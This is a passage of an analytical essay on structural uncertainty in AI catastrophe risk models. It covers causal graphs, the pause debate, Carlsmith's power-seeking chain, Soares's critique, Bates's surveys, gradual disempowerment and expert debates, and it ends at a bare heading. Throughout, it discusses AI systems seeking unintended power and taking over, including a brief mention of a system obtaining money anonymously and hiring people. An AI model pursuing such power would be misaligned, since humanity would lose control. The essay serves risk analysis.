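# Structural uncertainty about AI risk: what to do when experts draw different causal graphs

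## Disagreement about the graph and disagreement about the numbers

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about how to build a model: which factors belong in it, which of them cause which, and how they combine. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure everyone accepts. Both affect estimates of the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such event has happened, so analysts cannot estimate its probability from past frequency. Instead, they list the steps that could lead to one, assign a probability to each step and compute a total. Two analysts can reach different totals because they assigned different probabilities to the same steps or because they listed different steps. They can also reach the same total through different steps and then disagree about what to do.

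Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide AI risk modelling in much the same way in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. One task is to build scenarios by mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and the other is to estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. They found that most existing work treats the two separately. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that modellers choose a structure before they estimate any number, and have trouble revisiting the choice later. They found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which class of AI risk. They say that for catastrophic risks, people contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

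### Causal graphs and Bayesian networks

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to direct effects, with no loops. A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether it rained or how many companies train the largest AI models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that a direct cause in a small graph can become an indirect one in a larger graph that includes the step in between.

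The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), uses the example of a pavement beside a lawn. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The graph has no arrow from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables.

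The rules of probability always allow one to write the joint probability of n variables as a chain in which each variable depends on all those before it (the bar means "given"):

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The graph shortens this chain. Anyone who knows the values of a variable's direct causes, its "parents", learns nothing more about it from the other variables earlier in the order, so those drop out:

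P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the pavement, the product is P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables there are 64 combinations, and a full table would need 63 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. The product needs 17. A causal graph together with these conditional probabilities is a Bayesian network. The arrows are its structure and the 17 numbers are its parameters.

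### Observing and intervening

Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. Turning it on is an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside, as a policy does. To compute its effect, Pearl cuts the arrows that lead into the sprinkler, deletes the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product, sets the sprinkler to "on" wherever else it appears, and leaves the remaining factors alone. He assumes that each link is a separate mechanism that can change without disturbing the others. Without the arrows, even a complete table of joint probabilities would not be enough to compute the effect.

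The difference between observing an action and imposing it can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that the next AI systems will be hard to control. Developers pause with probability 80% if they are and 10% if they are not. If the systems are hard to control, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if developers carry on and 12% if they pause. If the systems are not hard to control, the risk is 5% if developers carry on and 2% if they pause. An outsider who observes a pause should infer that the systems are probably hard to control and put the risk at about 8.7%, compared with about 6.3% on observing no pause. Observed pauses are therefore associated with higher risk. But if a regulator imposes a pause regardless of the systems, the risk is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%, compared with 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% if everyone is made to carry on.

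### Where the numbers end and the structure begins

If someone ran a flawless study, with an unlimited sample, for every number that a model requires, parameter uncertainty would vanish, and any remaining error would come from the model's structure. The usual check on a model, which is to vary its inputs and watch the output, cannot reveal a missing arrow because every run uses the same arrows.

Terminology varies between fields. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, a review from health economics, uses "structural" for the simplifications and scientific judgments made in building and interpreting a model. *Defining uncertainty*, a paper on models for policy advice, reports that the regulatory and management sciences have no common terminology and do not fully agree on a typology of uncertainty.

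The distinction between the two kinds of disagreement is also somewhat blurry. An arrow with zero effect is the same as no arrow, so a modeller could draw every arrow that anybody has proposed and turn the argument about structure into an argument about strengths. This helps up to a point, but it still leaves out any factor that nobody has thought of, and it can require far too many probabilities to estimate. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a separate probability for each of the parents' 1,024 combinations, and there is hardly any data on AI catastrophe from which to estimate them.

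### How two graphs can differ

**A variable is missing.** Many omissions are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill, whose equations can leave out oxygen as long as there is always enough of it. An omission causes problems when the missing factor varies, especially if it is a common cause of two variables in the graph. Without the variable "hard to control", an analyst could see from the invented figures above only that catastrophes are more frequent after pauses. An analyst who read that as cause and effect would conclude that pausing adds more than two percentage points of risk, when it removes six.

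**An arrow is missing or reversed.** Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim that one variable has no direct effect on the other. Reversals are harder to catch because two graphs with opposite arrows can fit the same observations equally well. According to Pearl, observation cannot distinguish two graphs if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", places where arrows from two unlinked causes meet at a common effect. Reversing the arrow between season and rain changes neither the links nor the v-structures, so no amount of weather data would reveal the mistake.

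Suppose AI companies with a large market lead also spend more on safety. The lead might fund the safety work, or a reputation for safety might have won the customers. The correlation is the same either way, but a law that forced companies to spend more on safety would strengthen their lead only in the second case. An experiment could show which explanation is right, as could knowing whether the lead or the spending came first. Certain assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship can also reveal the direction of causation, but they mostly suit large samples of continuous measurements, which don't exist for AI catastrophe.

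**The causes combine differently.** An arrow shows that one variable depends on another, but not how. Take five independent causes, each with a 20% chance of occurring. If a catastrophe requires all five, its probability is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which is about 2,000 times higher with the same arrows. Dependence between the causes also matters. If the five always occur together, both rules give 20%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independence with little justification, since an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is likely to be good at the others. A finished Bayesian network includes the combination rule in its probability tables, so one could count the rule as a parameter. It belongs with structure here because modellers usually fix it when they draw the diagram, for instance as an AND or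 an OR gate in a fault tree (a chart that traces a failure back to its possible causes).

**Causal graphs often leave out time.** Suppose that a reliable safety technique and a dangerous AI system will both exist by 2050. A graph whose variables are "technique exists by 2050" and "dangerous system exists by 2050" has the same values whether the technique arrives ten years before the system or ten years after, although the outcome depends almost entirely on which comes first. A graph without loops also cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Modellers can represent both by including a separate copy of each variable for each period, but they then have many more numbers to estimate. According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk models are still snapshots of one likely path of attack against one assumed state of the defences.

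### Should careful developers pause?

Suppose the more careful AI developers are deciding whether to pause training more capable systems, and the less careful ones may not follow. The experts advising them are split between two causal graphs. In graph A, a pause gives developers time to finish more safety work before the most capable systems arrive, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In graph B, a pause lets the less careful developers take the lead and build those systems with weaker protections, which raises the risk. A third option is to keep developing and build an emergency response: the people, plans and technical means to detect a dangerous system early, shut it down and limit the damage. The risks of catastrophe, all invented, are as follows.

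| Option | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 10% | 10% |
| Pause | 4% | 16% |
| Build emergency response instead | 8% | 8% |

Both camps put the risk of catastrophe at 10% on the present course, so a survey that asked only for that number would show agreement between people who expect opposite results from a pause. Better estimates within graph A would not resolve this disagreement. If a member of camp A came to doubt that safety work achieves much, their estimate for a pause would rise from 4% towards 10%, but no higher. Reaching camp B's 16% requires the path through the less careful developers, which graph A does not include.

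Both graphs have real counterparts. The AI developer Anthropic gives the reasoning of graph B in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It explains that its previous policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

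*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is closer to graph A. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Lifland is replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland also takes rivals into account. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

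Much of the recent argument concerns the arrow from pausing to losing the lead. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, objects to careful companies stopping on their own with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. If a global pause proves impossible, Alexander would have them keep their lead and use it at the last moment, when very advanced AI systems can help with alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). This argument depends on timing, which neither graph A nor graph B includes. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a sensible pause would be conditional, with staff moving to alignment and product work and training resuming if nobody else stops. That would weaken the arrow without removing it. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage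 over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months of research, so a policy of slowing down may reduce American speed little or not at all. Parrack's objection is mostly about a number, the strength of the arrow. The dispute therefore involves uncertainty about both the graph and the numbers. These writers also use "pause" for different interventions, sometimes by a single company and sometimes by a country.

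### Deciding without an agreed model

Policy analysts call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the conceptual models that describe how the main forces in a system are related, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Graphs A and B differ on the first of these, which the DMDU Society, the field's professional association, describes as the model "that relates action to consequences". The example deliberately leaves out disagreement about values by assuming that both camps want only to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Values also matter in the actual debate, where Amodei cites the great benefits of AI, which a pause would presumably delay.

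If the developers cannot tell which graph is right, they might average the two, weighting each graph's answer by the probability that the graph is correct and adjusting the weights as evidence comes in. They would need to know whether causal graphs can be averaged this way and where the weights would come from. If the weights have no good basis, the developers might look for an action they can choose without averaging. Emergency response is an obvious candidate because it lowers the risk under both graphs, though under graph A it leaves the risk twice as high as a pause would.

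An average can hide disagreement about which option is best. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can differ widely in the damage they predict and still rank the available measures the same way, and that for a decision the shared ranking may matter more than accurate totals. In the pause example, by contrast, both graphs put the risk of the present course at 10%, but a pause is the best of the three options under graph A and the worst under graph B. The average risk of the present course is therefore 10% whatever weights the developers choose, just as it would be if the two camps agreed about everything.

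## How risk estimates change when the model's structure changes

The pause example used invented numbers, but Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much-discussed model from real estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody intended them to have. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

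Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what more power would allow them to do. The argument has six premises, each assigned a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

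| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
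| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%. Low-end probabilities give about 1%, and high-end ones give about 40%. Anyone who now regards the first premise as certain would get 7.9% from the other five central probabilities. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new probabilities for the premises, so a reader can't tell whether Carlsmith raised some of the six numbers or began to give more weight to catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

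That second possibility concerns the model's structure. Multiplying the six numbers is valid even if the premises are closely related, since each probability already takes the earlier premises as given. But the product covers only one route to catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises hold) + P(catastrophe although at least one premise fails)

Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound because it is only the first term. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. The total also deliberately excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

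### Catastrophe as the default

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) starts with a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith gives in an appendix. The argument's three premises are that the systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that the unsafe ones cause the catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

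Much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI and society. Soares expects AI systems to go quickly from harmless to overwhelming, and expects governments to waste any warning they get, as Soares thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith thinks that a vivid enough near-disaster could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. They could have had this argument within a single graph, but Soares also objected to the form of Carlsmith's model.

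People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of a forecast a probability near 50%. Six such probabilities multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%, so the result depends on how many steps the analyst divides the story into. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. Soares's own off-the-cuff estimates showed signs of it, coming to 69% with six premises, eight points lower than with three, although the underlying opinions were the same. Soares recommends letting the probabilities become more extreme along the chain, because if the first two surprising steps come true, whatever caused them probably makes the later steps likely too.

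Carlsmith had already tried to counter one framing effect by turning the argument round and listing ways in which humanity might be fine, with a total of about 95%. Soares replied that this was the same model seen from the other side. Any single item on Carlsmith's list is enough for survival, so six items at 50% each would put survival at 63 in 64. A fairer comparison would be with a model in which survival needs several things at once. Soares's example has three: at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes it seriously and competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. (Soares offered the numbers as an illustration only.)

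Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly need all three. Humanity might get through with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Soares's objection therefore applies to the survival chain too, which also omits a second term, the chance of surviving when a condition fails. Carlsmith also argued that some predictions really are conjunctions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be hit by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Doing this well means working out how many separate conditions an argument has and, if some underlying factor links them, making that factor a premise of its own. Carlsmith suggested that very rapid AI progress and general incompetence in society could be such factors.

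In 2022 Soares set out the conditions for survival at greater length. The world must be in a state where somebody can deploy AI to good effect, researchers must solve the technical problem well enough, and the organisation with the AI must be able to tell a real solution from a false one and act on it. Soares put the risk of ruin above 90%. Soares agreed that these conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and correctly concluded that however many conditions one adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that Soares is wrong about that competence. Competence is a common cause in the causal graph, and a model that omits it will give the wrong total even if every separate probability is right.

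Lifland makes a related criticism in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's steps are about whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, whereas Lifland would ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. If humanity arrives in 2070 unharmed but still in danger, it has met the first condition but not the second.

### The same numbers under two rules

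*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Carlsmith's model as an intersection of six conditions, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to occur, and Soares's as a union of conditions, any of which can cause one. As the earlier example of five causes showed, the choice between these rules can greatly change the total risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three safeguards (alignment techniques, government regulation and caution inside AI companies) fail with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 50%.

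In one graph the safeguards back each other up. Regulation catches what a careless company misses, and a well-aligned system does little harm even if a careless company runs it, so a catastrophe requires all three to fail. In the other graph the safeguards depend on each other, so one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. For instance, a good alignment technique is useless in a company that doesn't apply it. If the failures are independent, the same three probabilities give a risk of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% in the first graph and 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 79% in the second, close to Carlsmith's and Soares's respective totals.

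Now suppose the model includes competence as a common cause, and society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. The safeguards fail with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 15% if society is competent, and 70%, 55% and 85% if it is incompetent. The averages are still 40%, 30% and 50%, so surveying experts about each safeguard separately would not reveal any difference between this model and the previous one.

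| | All three must fail | One failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 6% | 79% |
| Failures linked by competence | 16% | 63% |

The common cause raises the lower total and reduces the higher one, because failures now tend to happen together. This narrows the gap between the two rules' totals but doesn't close it.

The rule also determines how much a measure reduces risk. Suppose the safeguards again fail independently, but researchers perfect alignment so that this safeguard never fails. In the first graph, the risk falls from 6% to zero. In the second, it falls from 79% to 65%, because either of the other safeguards can still fail. A funder who believed the first graph could spend everything on the most promising safeguard, while one who believed the second would have to fund work on all of them.

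Few people would defend either rule in its pure form. Carlsmith allows for catastrophes outside the chain, and Soares grants that very good technical work might make up for poor coordination. The disagreement is over how far the conditions can substitute for each other, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities.

### New numbers in the same chain

Bates, a health economist, noticed that little of the debate was about structure. A search of online AI risk forums found eleven models that gave a probability for every step. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews that put different numbers into Carlsmith's chain. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest in 2022, Bates kept the chain and studied the uncertainty in the numbers.

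Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He took the invention of advanced AI for granted, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives an overall risk of 18.7%. Asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. For the self-described experts, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Bates considered the answers consistent, but the multiplied figure was lower in both groups, as Soares would predict. Another explanation is that the direct question also covered catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

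Bates then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 on the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the picks to get one possible risk. After 5,000 rounds, about half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't offset it because a probability can't exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% already multiply to about 1.3%. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low values more influence than the ordinary mean does, and got 1.6%.

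A reader of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* objected to that summary, arguing that the figure to act on is the ordinary mean, which was 9.65% in the forum version of the essay, where the results were slightly different. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so you should accept the bet if it pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to turn it down. Bates replied that the spread matters more than any average, because a plan for a middling risk may suit neither a safe world nor a dangerous one.

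The reader partly agreed, but pointed out that many different spreads can average to the same probability. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of near-certain disaster and a 90% chance of near-certain safety. In either case, to judge whether a measure is worthwhile, one also has to know which part of the uncertainty it can affect. That depends on the causal graph, so the spread of the answers can't replace the graph.

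The sampling method also makes a structural assumption, that a respondent's answers to different steps are unrelated. Suppose one respondent gives each of the six steps 90% and another gives each 30%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two answers at random for each step, the average result is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Most of the forecasts it produces this way are ones neither respondent holds. Bates acknowledged that the method is very fragile when the steps are correlated, and left the correction to someone with more statistical expertise.

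Another reader made the more basic objection that a model in which many things must all happen pushes the risk estimate down, and that a survey makes this worse. The reader argued that a careful analyst might avoid the multi-stage fallacy, but that in any group of 42 respondents, some will answer near 50% because anything else feels overconfident, or will forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The reader thought the same survey with a Soares-style model would have produced a much higher estimate, which would have been too high.

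Bates accepted that the essay treated the structure as fixed and that uncertainty about it deserved a separate essay. But Bates didn't accept that a better structure would necessarily raise the estimate. The contest asked only about AI systems out of human control, and a model that made deliberate misuse easier might assign some of the risk to misuse instead. Bates agreed to make clear that the low figure applied to catastrophes from loss of control. The reader had also meant those catastrophes and still expected a higher figure.

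Bates had also tested a shorter chain by merging the steps into four. Very low risks became somewhat rarer, and the 1.6% figure hardly changed. This answers the suspicion that the result came from having too many steps, but not the second reader's objection, because the shorter chain still requires every step to happen.

### A race between catastrophe and alignment

In a second essay, Bates changed one feature of the chain's structure and kept as much of the rest as possible. Carlsmith's chain leaves out time, as many causal graphs do. Bates compares it to a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. In reality, several outcomes compete, and whichever comes first may rule out the others. For example, either a complete solution to alignment or a pandemic that killed everyone would prevent a later AI catastrophe.

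The new model has three runners:

- An out-of-control AI catastrophe, which must get through Carlsmith's steps.
- Alignment, defined as a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI falls to zero.
- Unrelated catastrophe, which covers other causes of extinction, permanent totalitarian rule, and people deliberately using AI to do either kind of harm.

Each transition between events has a probability and a duration. Bates drew the durations at random from answers to the 2022 survey and ran the simulation thousands of times to see which chain of events finished first. Bates kept the transition probabilities fixed at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the new structure, and assumed that AI would arrive before 2070.

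The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always arrive a few years too late. But individual dates varied widely, and about a fifth of the responses had alignment strictly before catastrophe. Counting those cases lowered the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. (Bates in one place calls this an increase of about 30%, but it is a decrease.) Something else came first in roughly a third of the cases where the original model had AI causing a catastrophe.

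Bates notes that quite a lot of the risk that dropped out of the AI estimate had moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than the fall suggests. A funder who cares only about AI risk should therefore interpret the result differently from one who cares about survival in general.

Because the model includes time, Bates could also estimate the effect of delay. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because alignment researchers had longer to finish. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though Bates wasn't confident that the model was sophisticated enough for such a judgment. Carlsmith's chain can't produce such a figure. Bates suggested using the same technique to estimate whether a pause by American companies alone would raise or lower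 the risk, which is close to the question on which graphs A and B differ. The existing model couldn't determine which graph is right, because it has no variable for which developers are in the lead.

Bates lists several other weaknesses. Alignment may come in stages, and the risk fell considerably further in a rough variant that also counted a reliable test for dangerous systems as success. Progress may depend more on money or expertise than on time. Governments may raise or cut spending on alignment as they see the danger grow, and neither Bates's model nor Carlsmith's handles that well. The survey had ambiguous questions, and Bates claims no expertise in AI. Bates also doesn't claim that the race model is simply better than the chain model. Carlsmith's model is vague about time, which protects it from being wrong about it, whereas a more detailed model can be "simple, compelling and wrong".

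Adding time to the model lowered the estimate by about a third. That is a small change compared with the range of 1% to 40% that Carlsmith got by varying the six probabilities, and it is smaller than the gap between Bates's experts and the full group of respondents. On this evidence, adding time matters less than the existing disagreements about numbers. The rule for combining conditions had a far greater effect in the example of the three safeguards, so one experiment on one structural choice can't show how much the others matter.

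### Graphs with other variables

All the models so far include an AI system that seeks power and humans who try to stop it. Other writers start from different variables.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. A scientific barrier may prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals would. They treat the four as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Success at alignment is enough for survival in this model, whereas in Soares's it is one of several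 requirements.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns of the philosophical limits of such "linear" models. The paper argues that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should reach a higher probability of doom than they might first expect, because of how the layers relate to each other. Counting outcomes is one way to see how this can happen. The layers come into play in order, since nobody needs to disable dangerous systems if a ban has stopped anyone from building them. This leaves five possible endings, four with survival at one of the layers and one with doom. A person who gives the five endings equal probability puts doom at 20%, while a person who gives each layer an even chance of failing puts it at 6.25%. Both start from ignorance, but their estimates differ by a factor of about three because they apply indifference to different sets of possibilities.

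Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), separates decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar scenario of an abrupt catastrophe, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative scenario, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, build up and interact. They weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. In this graph, no single AI system needs to be powerful enough to defeat humanity, and the final shock may look like an ordinary crisis.

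Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), go further and leave out the shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond. The effects reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments, which can then change the rules in those companies' favour. Humanity could lose control this way even if no AI system tried to seize power.

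Such a catastrophe falls outside Carlsmith's chain, because the fourth premise requires AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. It belongs to the second term of the equation above, for which Carlsmith allowed one or two percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that the chain has a probability of 5%, gradual disempowerment has a probability of 10%, and the two are independent. The total risk is then 14.5%, and completely solving the problem of power-seeking AI would reduce it only to 10%. An analyst using only Carlsmith's graph would expect that solution to eliminate the risk.

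Feedback is also central to both accounts, so a causal graph of either would need separate copies of its variables for each period. Neither account includes estimates for the arrows between these variables, so nobody can yet compare either account's total with Carlsmith's on equal terms.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead treat the speed of adoption as the central variable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI affects the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which takes much longer than inventing it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they now call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability,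 and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

In a graph, this view puts adoption between AI's capabilities and their effects on the world. If adoption is the bottleneck, slowing AI research has little effect on harm for some time, while reforming institutions and strengthening defences has more. Soares's model also has an arrow running directly from capabilities to effects. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable system with an internet connection could obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks, without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Both sides can accept rapid progress in AI and still disagree about whether that arrow exists.

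### Choosing between the structures

These graphs imply different measures, some of which conflict. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of control versus distribution. If the main danger is that many people get access to dangerous AI, it makes sense to restrict access to the most capable models and to research on them. If instead the main danger is that a few people or institutions gain too much power, it makes more sense to spread AI widely and to require transparency from governments and AI companies. According to the essay, neither extreme is likely to work well. A developer or government that acts on one graph may therefore raise the risk in another, as with the pause.

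Recalculating with a different model structure shows how much the estimate depends on the structure. It provides no evidence about which structure is right, because there is no observed catastrophe rate to compare the totals with. Bates's model is more realistic in one respect, which is a reason to prefer it but doesn't by itself make its 6.7% more accurate than 9.8%. The same reasoning would favour adding any of the other missing variables, and some of those would raise the total. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, adds a route to catastrophe, whereas Bates's race adds ways for one to be interrupted.

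The same problem arises in an individual's forecast. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* estimates the probability of doom from a series of claims about AI. The forecaster's own reasoning leads to 42.22%, and discounting that reasoning lowers the estimate to 17.42%. This final figure was higher than in the previous version, mostly because the forecaster discounted less heavily and only partly because of new evidence about AI. A reader who saw only the final figures from the two versions could easily have attributed the whole increase to new evidence.

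The absence of a catastrophe so far is compatible with all of these structures, but some of them make different predictions about what should happen before one. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before AI failures reach the scale of a trillion dollars, and thinks humanity might well contain a failure of that size. Soares considers such failures unlikely, because a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage is probably not far from being able to kill everyone. Soares's view would lose support if AI caused damage on that scale and people brought it under control. Carlsmith's view would lose support if AI systems went from minor incidents to overwhelming ability within months, although by then there might be little time left to use the information. Gradual disempowerment would show up in other ways, such as governments relying less and less on taxes from human work.

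## What surveys and structured debates show about expert disagreement

Carlsmith, Soares and the other modellers each worked out their own structure. Surveys and organised debates can show how common such differences are among experts and whether they persist after long discussion. But few researchers have asked experts for a causal graph, so most of the evidence about graphs is indirect.

Much of the evidence on expert disagreement comes from an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. In the institute's forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually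 good record of predicting events, mostly political ones over a year or two.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the sample can't show how common either view is.

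The participants read, argued in an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

| Median answers | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same risk, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
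| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The small convergence that did occur had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments well.

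The definition of catastrophe affects how to interpret the gap. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent loss of human power that left most people alive and prosperous wouldn't count, although it would under Carlsmith's definition. Someone mainly worried about gradual disempowerment could therefore have given a low estimate.

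Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The lack of a winner is normal for adversarial collaborations. In surveys and interviews for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), 29 scholars from 13 such projects most often reported a deeper understanding of the problem as the outcome. The sample included only people who had completed a collaboration, so the results across all collaborations may be worse.

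### How to score a crux

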